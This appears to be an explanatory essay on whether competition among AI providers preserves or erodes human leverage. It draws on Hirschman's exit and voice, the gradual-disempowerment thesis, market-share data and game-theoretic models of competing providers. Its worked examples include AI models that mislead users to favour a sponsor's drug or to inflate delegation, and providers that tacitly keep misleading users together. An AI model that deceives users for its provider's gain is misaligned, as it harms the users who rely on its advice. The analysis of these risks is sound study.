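# Do many competing AI providers preserve human leverage or speed its erosion?

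## What is human leverage, and how could AI erode it?

An AI provider is an organisation that develops AI models and offers them to others, by subscription, by metered access or by releasing the model itself. A handful of providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell access to advanced systems. Many of their customers are adopters, meaning firms and public bodies that use a provider's AI in their own work, such as a bank that uses it to answer account holders or a ministry that uses it to sort applications. Providers compete hard on capability and price. People disagree about whether this competition helps or harms everyone else, and the disagreement is mainly about how it affects human leverage.

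A person or group has leverage when it can make others consider its interests, because they need something from it or because it can harm them. Unlike goodwill, leverage gives others a lasting reason to treat people well. A landlord who mends the roof out of kindness may stop when his mood changes, but one who would otherwise lose his tenants has reason to keep mending it. Much of the decent treatment people get from employers, companies and governments depends on leverage.

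### Where leverage comes from

The most basic source of human leverage is being needed. A hospital cannot run without nurses, so its managers weigh what nurses want even when no nurse complains. People also gain leverage from being able to leave, as customers, employees or emigrants, and from being able to compel others through lawsuits, regulation or elections.

Leverage depends on both being needed and being able to leave. Serfs were needed but had little leverage because they could not leave. Being free to leave gives little leverage to someone nobody needs, because nobody will pay to keep them. In the mid-nineteenth century, several American states and territories gave married women the right to own property, partly to attract women as residents. Employers in the Northeast wanted them for industry and domestic service, and western territories wanted settlers so that they could qualify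 for statehood. Competition between governments raised women's standing because each government wanted them to come.

Compulsion also gets much of its force from people whose cooperation the state needs. It looks less dependent on need, since a pensioner's vote counts as much as a surgeon's. But a vote binds a government only if officials carry out the result, and a law works only if most people obey it without being forced to.

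*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) offers a formal model of how these sources of leverage combine. In the model, people and AI divide one unit of resources. (If AI remains a tool, the second party is whoever controls it.) People have leverage because the AI side depends on what they supply and because they can harm it if bargaining fails. Dependence is measured by θ, the fraction of its productivity that the AI side keeps when people no longer receive enough to sustain their labour and institutions. At θ = 0 the AI side produces nothing without them, and at θ = 1 it loses nothing. Suppose that people need a share *x* of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI, and that this share also sustains their work. If the AI side does not care about people and they cannot harm it, a deal that leaves both sides better off than they would be without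 each other exists only when θ < 1 − *x*. With *x* at 0.4 and θ at 0.3, the AI side gains from any deal in which it gives up less than 0.7 of the resources, so it can give people the 0.4 they need and still gain. If θ rises to 0.7, it will give up at most 0.3, which is too little.

The ability to impose costs can make up the difference. Mohseni measures these costs as a fraction γ of everything the AI side could produce with all the resources. When θ reaches 1, people keep their old position only if γ is larger than *x*. Because γ is a fraction, a strike or fine of fixed size gives people less leverage as output grows. Mohseni defends, but does not derive, the assumption that θ rises and γ falls as AI becomes more capable. If new kinds of work for people keep appearing, θ may never get close to 1.

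### Exit and voice

Economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* gives the standard account of how people use leverage against a supplier or institution that is getting worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice and defined as any attempt "to change, rather than escape from, an objectionable state of affairs". A dissatisfied customer can buy elsewhere or ask for the manager, and a citizen can emigrate or protest. Exit is simple and quiet, but the supplier learns only that something is wrong, whereas voice takes effort and lets people explain the problem.

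Voice has more effect when the person complaining could credibly leave, so a choice of suppliers strengthens it. But people who can leave easily have less reason to complain. Hirschman's best-known example is a state school in decline. The parents who care most about teaching are the first to move their children to private schools, and they are also the ones who would have pressed the head teacher, sat on the committees and pointed out exactly what had gone wrong. The school keeps the families who notice least or cannot afford to go. Hirschman suggested that a tight monopoly might be preferable for goods of this sort, because it keeps the most demanding customers from leaving.

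Exit does not always weaken voice. Hirschman revisited the question in 1993, after the collapse of East Germany, where the mass departures of 1989 had pushed people who wanted to stay to protest for reform.

Few studies measure complaints directly, because firms rarely publish the ones they get. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, instead collected all the tweets, several million in total, that mentioned or addressed the seven major US airlines between August 2012 and July 2014. They matched tweets to the sender's location and compared them with daily records of late flights. Complaints rose when punctuality fell, and rose more sharply at airports where the airline ran a large share of the flights. Airlines were also more likely to reply to customers from places they dominated. Gans and colleagues suggest that each passenger brings in a higher margin where competition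 is weak, so the airline has more reason to make amends and passengers have more reason to speak up. Their model still includes at least two firms and a real threat to leave, so it does not support outright monopoly. They could also see only the airlines' public replies on Twitter.

If the pattern of the school carries over to AI, adopters with staff who can test a model and read its safety documentation are the most likely to notice when a provider cuts corners. They are probably also the best equipped to switch.

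### The gradual disempowerment argument

Hirschman assumed that the school wants pupils and the state wants citizens. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what happens when that stops being true. They worry that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation step by step, without any sudden seizure of power.

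Kulveit and colleagues observe that large social systems serve people fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this. They give two reasons why the systems do so. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The systems also cannot function without people, which Kulveit and colleagues think matters more. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of national output, and pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which they have mainly because companies need their work.

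States have similarly depended on their populations for workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and have needed most citizens to comply without coercion. Drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence pushed rulers to extend schooling and political rights. Even a dictatorship has to staff its security service with people who might refuse an order. As evidence for the reverse, they cite rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. These governments tax their citizens less, depend on them less, and are less accountable to them.

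AI substitutes for human labour and judgement in most of these roles at once. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex work, but AI may be able to do the complex work too. As firms and states replace people, both supports weaken together. Workers whom nobody needs cannot strike effectively, and households without wages have little spending to withhold. A government that funds itself from AI profits and polices with AI loses less by ignoring its voters. The paper makes a similar argument about culture, that harmful ideologies used to fail when they ruined the communities that held them, but that this limit disappears once AI systems can produce and spread ideas among themselves.

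Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one system to make up for people's losses in another shifts the burden to the second system. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, for instance, people would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them, so the state would have leverage over them. They add that wealth gained in one sphere buys influence in others, as when tobacco companies spent decades influencing both legislators and public attitudes.

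At first, people could grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. Under absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to obtain land, energy and food in an economy that has little use for them. Both could happen even if AI obeys its makers, as long as managers, ministers and customers each choose the better tool. Kulveit and colleagues admit that it is hard to judge how much the implicit support matters, because nobody has yet seen a modern society without it. Critics such as the economics writer Noah Smith expect well-paid work for people to survive even if AI does every task better.

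### Two views of competition among providers

Defenders of competition start from the danger of a single supplier. If most work comes to run on AI, whoever controls the only good AI can set the price and terms of almost everything, and can threaten to cut off access. Rivals remove that threat. A provider knows it will lose customers if it raises prices, spies on them or bends its model towards its owner's politics. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention (2025)*, a study of AI supply chains, describes what happens without such pressure: when a few providers supply everyone, they can offer opaque terms that disclaim responsibility, and a single failure can hit health care, finance and education at once. On this view governments gain too, since a minister who can buy from several firms need not accept any one firm's demands.

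*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models an extreme case, in which an AI far beyond human ability lives off what people produce. People who cannot flee face "a true monopolist", which takes a regular cut and gives nothing back, and they end up worse off than people who can. They still probably avoid catastrophe, because a patient AI leaves them enough reason to keep producing. But this protection lasts only while people produce something the AI wants.

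The opposing view is that competition disciplines providers on what customers notice, such as price, speed and ability, but doesn't support the safeguards that protect everyone else. Safeguards are anything a provider does to limit harm from its AI, from testing and monitoring to delaying a release. They take money and time, and largely benefit people who aren't paying for them. A provider that delays a release by three months may lose its customers if five rivals are close behind, while a provider with no rivals could safely wait. Competition also makes AI cheaper and better sooner, so replacing workers becomes profitable sooner. And each provider has reason to lobby against rules that would slow it down.

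On this account, exit itself contributes to the erosion of human leverage. When millions of customers each pick the most capable system at the lowest price, their choices add up to an economy that needs fewer of them. Nobody voted for that result, and no customer can prevent it by switching providers.

### Three contests

Part of the disagreement comes from using "competition" to mean three different things. Providers compete to sell AI. Adopters compete within their own industries, using the AI they have bought. States compete for wealth and military strength.

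Only the contest among providers offers a choice of provider, and only that contest would end with a merger or monopoly. States would still compete if each country had exactly one provider, perhaps more fiercely, because each government would equate its provider's success with national security. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that keep people in charge of defence and administration to fall behind those that hand more to AI. They cite a 2024 study of how rivalry shapes the internal structure of states, in which MacInnes and colleagues write that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

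Suppose two accounting firms in the same town compete to prepare yearly accounts for local shops. Each set of accounts costs £300 in staff time and sells for £400. One firm starts using an AI system for the routine sorting, matching and first drafts, and its staff cost falls to £100. If several AI providers compete for its business, the AI might add £20, for a total of £120. The firm can now cut its fee by as much as £180 and still make at least as much on each set as before. The other firm's partners may like their staff and distrust the software, but their clients can compare fees, so within a year or two the partners must automate or close.

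If there were only one AI provider, it could charge £120 for each set of accounts instead of £20. The total cost would be £220, still £80 below the old cost, so the second firm would face the same decision with a little more time to make it. The monopoly would change who keeps the savings and perhaps how fast the trade changes, but the two firms would compete as before.

Workers can lose leverage before AI fully replaces them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will first compete with teams of people and AI together. In the accounting case, an accountant would go from checking all the drafts to checking a sample, because a competing firm checks fewer. Clients may add to the pressure. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described in 2023 how automated companies could come to prefer dealing with other automated companies, which close transactions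 faster. A shop that uses AI for its own books might then drop an accountant who takes days to reply.

Unlike competing providers, a sole provider can refuse to sell the service or charge more than £200 for each set of accounts. Either choice removes the saving, so both firms keep their staff, but the provider would then have no accounting firms as customers.

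## How much choice of provider do customers really have?

The two accounting firms could escape a sole provider's terms only if another company sold a comparable system, and in late 2026 several did. Four US providers sell leading general-purpose models to both businesses and consumers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's earlier venture xAI and sells the Grok models. Meta also builds large models, and Microsoft sells an assistant, Copilot, that runs largely on other companies' models. Mistral in France and several Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, sell less capable or cheaper alternatives.

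The number of providers is much larger if it includes companies that only run models others developed. By that count, OpenRouter, a service that gives developers a single connection to many models, covered more than 500 models and more than 80 providers in August 2026, according to Contrary Research's *OpenRouter* (2026).

How many of these providers are real alternatives depends on the job. A firm that wants AI to find flaws in a large body of software probably needs one of the best few models, while one that wants its receipts sorted could use any of dozens. New sellers can win simpler work quickly. Ramp, a US company that issues corporate cards and pays invoices for other businesses, tracks which AI products its customers buy. Ramp's *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* reports that Jev, an inexpensive model from TypeSafe AI, reached 1% of businesses within a month.

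### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the sellers' percentage shares. Four firms with a quarter of the market each give an index of 2,500 (4 × 25²). If their shares are 40, 40, 10 and 10, the index is 3,400, because squaring gives larger firms more weight. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, which is four in the first market and about 2.9 in the second. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

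Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8 per cent of the businesses on Ramp's platform paid Anthropic, 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI and 6.3 per cent paid SpaceXAI. Google's figure in the spring was 4.5 per cent. Many firms pay more than one provider, so these are not market shares, but scaling them to add up to 100 gives a rough concentration index of 4,000, the score of two and a half equal firms. The true score is probably lower, because many businesses get Gemini through Google's Workspace office package and Ramp sees no separate payment. The calculation also counts a firm that spends $50 the same as one that spends $5 million.

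### Shared suppliers and investors

Concentration can be low among AI providers but high among their suppliers. Suppose ten providers each have a tenth of the market, which gives a concentration index of 1,000. If nine of them buy their chips from one maker and the tenth buys the same amount from another, the index for chips is 8,200. A customer who dislikes one provider has nine others to try, but if the main chip maker raises its prices or stops deliveries, nine of the ten providers are in trouble at the same time.

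Nvidia designs most of the chips on which AI companies train and run their models. Google and Amazon design their own, but all three companies rely mainly on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, to make their chips. An earthquake or a blockade that stopped TSMC's factories would leave every leading US provider short of chips, and customers could not avoid the shortage by switching providers.

Providers also rent data centres from one another. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic's users had frequent outages and usage limits. In *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, Ramp expected a new deal with SpaceX to ease the computing shortage behind them. Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month (Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, citing TechCrunch). SpaceX sells Grok, which competes with Anthropic's Claude models, and also houses part of Anthropic's computing. In a dispute it could threaten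 to withdraw that capacity, but it would risk losing about $15 billion a year in income.

Investors overlap too. Google and Amazon each own part of Anthropic, Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and some investors back both a provider and its customers. Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026), a weak source because it reposts market commentary, describes one example. The investment firm Coatue co-led a $2.3 billion funding round for the maker of Cursor, a popular programming tool, and Nvidia and Google also invested. Three months later, Coatue and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, led a $30 billion round for Anthropic, and Nvidia invested again. Cursor spends much of its money on Anthropic's models, so some of Coatue's investment in Cursor becomes revenue for Anthropic.

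A fund with stakes in two rivals gains little when one takes customers from the other, so it has less reason to want a price war. There is no sign yet that this has weakened price competition. Ramp found that the average price of a million tokens, the short pieces of text that providers use to measure usage, fell 21 per cent in a month in the autumn of 2026. Cheaper computing could explain some of the fall, but providers under no competitive pressure could have kept the savings.

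### What business customers do with their choice

Ramp has the most detailed public evidence on whether firms use their choice of AI providers. Its economists use card payments and invoices from more than 50,000 businesses to count how many pay each provider in a given month. The table shows the percentages as Ramp first published them.

| Month | Pay OpenAI | Pay Anthropic | Pay both | Pay for any AI |
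|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 35.8 | 14.3 | – | 44.8 |
| January 2026 | 35.9 | 19.5 | 16 | 46.8 |
| April 2026 | 32.3 | 34.4 | about 23 | 50.6 |
| October 2026 | 40.6 | 44.8 | at least 28.6 | 56.8 |

The last two figures for firms that pay both are calculated. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reported in May that 52 per cent of the firms paying either company paid both, which works out at about 23 per cent of all firms. For October, the two companies' shares add up to 85.4 per cent, but only 56.8 per cent of firms paid for any AI, so at least 28.6 per cent of firms, or half of those that buy AI, paid both.

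Anthropic had about two-fifths as many customers as OpenAI in October 2025 and passed it the following April. In most business software, a challenger needs years to do that. However, comparisons between months are shaky. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* originally put OpenAI's share for October 2025 at 35.8 per cent, but Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) cites Ramp's index for a figure of 40.6 per cent. By the later figure, OpenAI's share was the same in October 2025 and October 2026, so some of its apparent gain between April and October 2026 may come from changes to Ramp's data.

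The sample also leaves out free use and employees who pay for AI themselves, and The Decoder points out that it skews heavily towards US companies and measures who pays, not how much they use. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, uses what appears to be the same series to claim that more than half of all businesses pay for AI, but the data can support that claim only for firms that use Ramp. Ramp also has a commercial interest in the idea that firms should move between providers, because it sells a service that routes each request to a suitable model.

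#### Leaving or adding

When a better or cheaper rival appears, most firms seem to add it and keep the provider they have. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* reports that in early 2026, when Anthropic was growing fast, about 79 per cent of its customers also paid OpenAI. About 4 per cent of each company's business customers cancelled in a typical month, and OpenAI would have been losing customers faster if firms had been dropping it for Anthropic. If every customer were equally likely to leave, a provider losing 4 per cent a month would lose about 39 per cent of its customers in a year.

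Cancellations probably understate how much firms can punish a provider. A firm with accounts at both companies can move nine-tenths of its work from one to the other in an afternoon, and Ramp would still count it as a customer of both. Its staff already know the second system and its lawyers have approved the contract, so the firm has already incurred most of the switching cost (the money, time, data or quality a customer loses by changing provider).

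More firms have now used several providers. *The Great AI Switching*, a third-party dashboard that draws on Ramp's card data, shows that the share of OpenAI's customers who had used another AI provider first rose from 2 per cent in March 2024 to 20 per cent in February 2026. Ramp reported in May that 43 per cent of Anthropic's customers had "switched" from another vendor. Half of the two companies' customers pay both, so many of those firms may have added Anthropic without dropping another vendor.

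Spending has shifted between providers most clearly among new customers. In early December 2025, OpenAI received about 60 per cent of what first-time business buyers spent on OpenAI and Anthropic. By March 2026, Anthropic received more than 73 per cent, according to Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026). A provider's share of new customers' spending can therefore fall quickly even if few of its existing customers leave.

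#### Why firms can move

Programs usually use a model by sending it text over the internet and reading its reply. Most providers' systems work in roughly this way, so developers can often change model by editing a few settings. In Credal's *Ramp's Ian Macomber on Building Model-Agnostic Systems*, a Ramp executive says that companies now design their software to switch between models very quickly.

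Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a gateway that gives developers access to many models. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* summarises Vercel's data for autumn 2026, which show use of a typical model peaking within four weeks of launch. In September, almost 17 per cent of use went to models less than two weeks old. These developers probably switch more readily than most buyers, since they chose a tool that makes switching easy. The four most widely used paid models on the gateway all came from Anthropic, so much of the movement may be upgrades from one Anthropic model to the next, which put no pressure on the company because it keeps the customer.

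Switching providers is harder for some kinds of work than others. A bank that uses AI to answer account holders has to repeat its tests and security reviews with each new model, and may have to retrain staff. Even when switching would save money, firms often don't do it. SiliconANGLE reported Ramp's claim that one in three customers of its tool for managing AI spending has access to a cheaper model that handles the same task just as well. Ramp was promoting the tool, so the number may be too high.

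#### Who gets the discounts

Large buyers have the most bargaining power. In *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, says he has heard from businesses that have signed or seen contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic that the contracts rarely commit a customer to spending more than usual. When they do, the provider discounts its list prices. These accounts are secondhand and come only from the customers' side, but they are consistent with how concentrated spending is. One per cent of businesses account for 80 per cent of the revenue that the two companies earn from firms on Ramp.

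The median firm spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, while the typical firm in the top 1 per cent spends about $10,200. For firms with 20 staff, that comes to $326 and $204,000 a month. No provider will change its terms to keep the median firm as a customer. That firm can still benefit when bigger spenders force down list prices, but it has no say over what providers offer to win those spenders back.

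A provider can depend heavily on a few buyers. Freedom Bunker, citing a Reuters report on Anthropic's share prospectus, says that two unnamed customers brought in nearly a quarter of the company's revenue in 2025, and guesses that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant. Such customers have leverage because either could have noticeably reduced Anthropic's revenue by moving its users to another model.

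### Individual users

The best study of paying consumers found that they are not loyal to their AI providers, though individuals might seem more tied to a provider than firms are. Individuals have no purchasing department to compare offers, and an assistant that stores past conversations becomes more useful the longer they use it. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses US credit and debit card records from January 2021 to April 2026, covering 174 million people and 114 billion transactions. Its main analysis includes only months in which someone made at least 20 transactions, so that the researchers could be fairly sure of seeing each person's main card. This left 82 million people.

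In April 2026, 2.9 per cent of these consumers paid for a service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, nearly all of them on plans that cost $30 a month or less. Depending on the provider, only 20 to 45 per cent of paying customers were still subscribed a year later, a lower share than for many other subscriptions. Switching rose around major model releases. As the services became more capable, fewer people paid for several at once, whereas the share of firms on Ramp doing so rose. A consumer who wants help with emails and homework may now find one general assistant enough, while a firm can give its engineers one model and its sales team another.

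Egan and colleagues then built a model of what consumers want. Their main difficulty was that someone who pays for both ChatGPT and Claude may simply like AI, or may find that each makes the other more useful. The difference matters for competition because the services can replace each other in the first case, while in the second, losing one makes the other less valuable. Since the data follow the same people over time, the model can separate lasting tastes from the added value of a second subscription.

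The results suggest that people who value one provider's AI product tend to value its rivals' products too, and that preferences for particular providers are small by comparison. Consumers are also very sensitive to price. Egan and colleagues conclude that a provider could gain lasting power over consumers only by building a model whose quality rivals could not match, and observe that the leading models have so far converged in quality.

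Some of the turnover may have nothing to do with rivals. A subscriber who cancels may have gone back to the free version of the same assistant or given up on AI, and card records don't show which. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and one of its researchers is a paid consultant to Fiserv, the payments company that supplied the data, according to Market Business News' *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*.

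The larger gap is that the study covers only people who pay. OpenAI says it serves 1.2 billion users a week, and most people who use an AI assistant use a free one. They don't see a monthly charge that might lead them to reconsider, and switching mainly takes effort. Someone who has told an assistant about a bad back, a vegetarian daughter and a half-finished novel would have to explain it all again to the next one, and might lose files and routines built around the old one. No study on this scale has measured how much this discourages free users from switching.

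Bundling also weakens choice. Ramp describes Google and Microsoft as having indirect lock-in, because they can add AI to office software that customers already use. A teacher whose school runs on Google Workspace may find Gemini beside her inbox and never try anything else. If she dislikes it, she cannot cancel, because the school signed the contract. She can complain to the head teacher, but that would put pressure on Google only if the school were willing to switch its email, documents and calendars too.

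### When the provider leaves

A provider can also stop serving a customer, as happened to Cursor in 2026. Cursor is a programming tool that offers a choice of AI models, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters that SpaceX agreed in June to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase in August. SpaceX owns an AI provider, so the purchase gave it control of a large customer of its rivals.

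Analysts had seen the danger before the deal closed. An article summarised on daily.dev pointed out that Anthropic had restricted access to its models for Windsurf, another programming tool, in 2025, when OpenAI was reported to be about to buy it. The article advised companies that depended on Cursor to demand change-of-control clauses, which set out what happens to a contract when one side gets a new owner.

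Cursor's contract with OpenAI had such a clause, and it worked in OpenAI's favour. On 28 August, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would withhold future models in the meantime, including Astra, its most advanced. OpenAI said this notice, 76 days, was the longest the contract allowed. It said it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms of service. Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms as well. Twitter and xAI both now belong to SpaceX.

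OpenAI had a commercial reason too, since it sells its own programming tool, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) described the decision as using access to models to compete. It is hard to say which motive weighed more, because distrust of SpaceX and a wish to help Codex would both have led to the same letter.

Programmers who used Cursor had not provoked this and had no part in the negotiations. Their losses were limited, because Cursor still offered other providers' models and they could keep using OpenAI's existing ones by connecting their own OpenAI accounts, but no other provider sold Astra. European law offered little help, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026), because the EU's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who leave a provider but not those whose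 provider drops them.

OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access. On 12 November it extended that access without setting a new cutoff date, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. Cursor, which SpaceX had by then renamed Grok Build, would keep OpenAI's models and gain the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), carrying a Reuters report, says the deal included stronger protections on how SpaceX could use the models and their outputs.

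OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. According to Clubic, TechCrunch guessed at three possible reasons: OpenAI did not want to lose a popular sales channel before going public, SpaceX wanted to keep OpenAI's models in a product it had just bought for $60 billion, or SpaceX hoped to win OpenAI as a tenant for its data centres. If any of these is right, Cursor kept its access because its new owner had something OpenAI wanted. A small software company would have had little to offer except its monthly payments. It could not copy SpaceX's deal either, because the companies did not disclose the price or the details of the new protections.

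## Can rival providers serve users well when none of them shares the users' interests?

Leaving a provider helps a user only if another would treat her better, and every provider has aims of its own, such as promoting a sponsor's products, selling advertising or winning people over to its owner's politics. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that competing providers with such aims can still serve a user almost as well as one that fully shared her interests, as long as their aims diverge.

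In their model, a user must choose an action without knowing the state of the world, as when a doctor picks a drug without being sure what is wrong with the patient. The providers have information the user lacks, and each cares which action she takes. Each provider first commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its AI will reply at any point in any conversation. Releasing a trained model is roughly such a commitment. The user learns how each model behaves, decides which to consult and what to ask, and then acts. Everyone's payoff depends only on the user's action and the true state.

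Collina and colleagues study the Nash equilibria of this game, the situations in which no provider could do better by changing only its own rule.

### Two drug companies and a doctor

Their example is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Suppose she has ten patients, six who need drug A and four who need drug B, and only the AI can tell which patients need which drug. The right drug is worth 1 point to the patient. Each drug's maker runs a provider, which also gains 1 point when a patient gets the right drug, plus 2 points whenever the doctor prescribes its maker's drug.

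| Patient needs | Doctor prescribes | Patient's benefit | A's maker | B's maker | Makers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| A | B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Each maker prefers its own drug regardless of what the patient needs. If A's maker were the only provider, its model could recommend A every time. The doctor knows that most of her patients need A, so she would have no reason to overrule the model, and four patients would get the wrong drug. A's maker would collect 26 points and B's maker 6.

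If B's maker then offers an honest model, the doctor switches to it and all ten patients get the right drug. B's maker now gets 18 points, and A's maker drops to 22. A's maker cannot restore the old result by misleading her again, because she has a better alternative.

The last column of the table shows why honesty wins. In every row, the makers' average minus 1 equals the patient's benefit. A prescription that favours one maker hurts the other by the same amount, so the two biases cancel.

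### The condition and the theorem

The general condition is that some weighted average of the providers' payoffs, shifted by a constant, stays close to the user's own payoff. The weights cannot be negative and they add up to 1. Writing *U*ᵢ for provider *i*'s payoff, *u* for the user's, *w*ᵢ for the weights and *c* for the constant, the condition is

|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε

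for every action *a* and state *y*. In the doctor's case both weights are ½, *c* is −1 and ε is 0. Nobody has to know the weights or apply them, since the proof needs only that they exist.

If the condition holds and the user picks the one provider that serves her best, then in every equilibrium she does at most 2ε worse than she would with a provider that had exactly her aims. If she did worse than that in some equilibrium, any provider could win her over by offering the model a perfectly aligned provider would offer, and she would act the same way whichever provider offered it. In equilibrium no provider can gain from making that offer, so the weighted average of their payoffs cannot rise either. But that average follows the user's payoff to within ε, and her payoff would rise by more than 2ε. The average would therefore have to rise, which is a contradiction.

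Collina and colleagues prove two more versions of the result. The first lets the user consult every provider before acting, and holds if a perfectly aligned provider could lead her to her best action. The second allows for a user who reports her beliefs honestly but sometimes picks a slightly worse option. Her guarantee is weaker, and it requires that her information and the providers' overlap enough for each to be less useful once she has the other.

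Providers with opposite biases can still serve a user badly if they ignore each other. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer about six defendants, four of them guilty. The judge would convict everyone without further evidence, so a prosecutor who thinks he is her only source has no reason to reveal anything. A defence lawyer who makes the same assumption vouches for the two innocent defendants and two guilty ones. Facing even odds, the judge acquits all four and so gets two cases wrong, although the two lawyers' payoffs add up exactly to hers. A prosecutor who knew what the defence was doing would have exposed the two guilty defendants among those four.

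### A bias that every provider shares

If one provider pursues *h* + *b* and another pursues *h* − *b*, where *h* is the user's good and *b* is an interest on which the two are opposed, the average of their goals is *h*, as with the two drug makers. But AI providers also have interests in common, above all that people use AI more. If *e* is that shared interest, the providers pursue *h* + *b* + *e* and *h* − *b* + *e*, and the average is *h* + *e*. Weighting the providers unequally would bring *b* back without removing *e*, because both goals contain *h* + *e*.

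The constant *c* removes *e* only if *e* is the same whatever the user does. It would remove a grant paid to every provider regardless of her choices, but not a gain that grows with use, because she chooses how much to use AI. The one exception is a shared interest that rises and falls with her good, as it would if people used AI more exactly when it helped them.

Suppose a user has ten tasks and would do best to delegate six to AI and do four herself. Each right choice is worth 1 point to her and to both providers, and both providers also gain 2 points whenever she delegates. If both models advise her to delegate everything, each provider collects 26 points. If either model becomes honest, she delegates only six tasks and each provider collects 22. Neither provider has a reason to change, so she can go on delegating the four tasks she should have kept. Honest advice from both would also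 be an equilibrium, but the theorem can no longer rule out the one in which both advise her to delegate everything. The smallest possible ε is 1 point, and subtracting 2ε from her best possible payoff of 1 point per task leaves −1, which guarantees her nothing.

A third provider with the opposite interest would help. If it pursued *h* − *e*, giving it a weight of ½ and the other two ¼ each would bring the average back to *h*. A company that charges a flat monthly fee and pays for the computing behind every answer may be such a provider, because it would sometimes prefer its subscribers to ask less.

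Collina and colleagues also leave out the profit that providers make from being chosen, which could help the user. Suppose a delegated task earns 4 points for the provider that does it and nothing for the other, and that two misleading providers split her tasks evenly. Each collects 26 points, as before. If one becomes honest and wins all her tasks, it collects 34, so it gains by being honest. But once its rival becomes honest too, each collects only 22.

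Both providers would be better off if neither had started. Since each can study the other's model soon after release, a provider that stops misleading her can expect to gain 8 points only until its rival catches up, and then to lose 4 points permanently. Two patient rivals could therefore keep misleading her without discussing it. The theorems do not rule this out, because an equilibrium excludes only the gains that a provider can make by acting alone.

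### How closely real models fit

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of imperfect models can match a person's values. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini score 1,000 moral scenarios while answering as an ordinary person, and treated those scores as the user's values. They then reworded the instruction 100 times to create 100 slightly different providers. The best weighted mix had about 52 per cent less squared error than the best single provider. In a similar test that used people's average film ratings as the user's values, the best mixes cut the error by 71 to 75 per cent, but a plain average of the models did worse than the best single model.

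The design of these tests makes the condition easier to meet. All 100 providers were the same model given different instructions, and in the moral test the user was that model too, so any blind spots the user and providers shared would not show up as error. The tests also measured average error, while the theorem requires the gap to be small for every action that could arise in equilibrium. A more realistic test compared individual Americans' survey answers with those of nine language models, and a mix of models again matched people's answers better than any single model did.

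Collina and colleagues also computed the equilibria of small games with up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts and usually better, and adding a second provider often brought a large gain. These results are encouraging for a market with only a few leading providers, but each provider added in these games had a different bias, and a second provider with the same bias as the first would have added little.

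### Many users and personalised models

A single user can represent many only if they all want the same thing. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to users who want different things and find that the result depends on whether providers can tailor their models to each user.

Suppose two users both want to know the truth about something. One provider wants the first user to know it, but cares more that the second user does not. The other provider has the same preferences with the users swapped. If each provider can offer only one model to everybody, that model informs both users or neither, so neither provider informs anyone. If they can personalise their models, the first provider informs the first user and the second provider informs the second.

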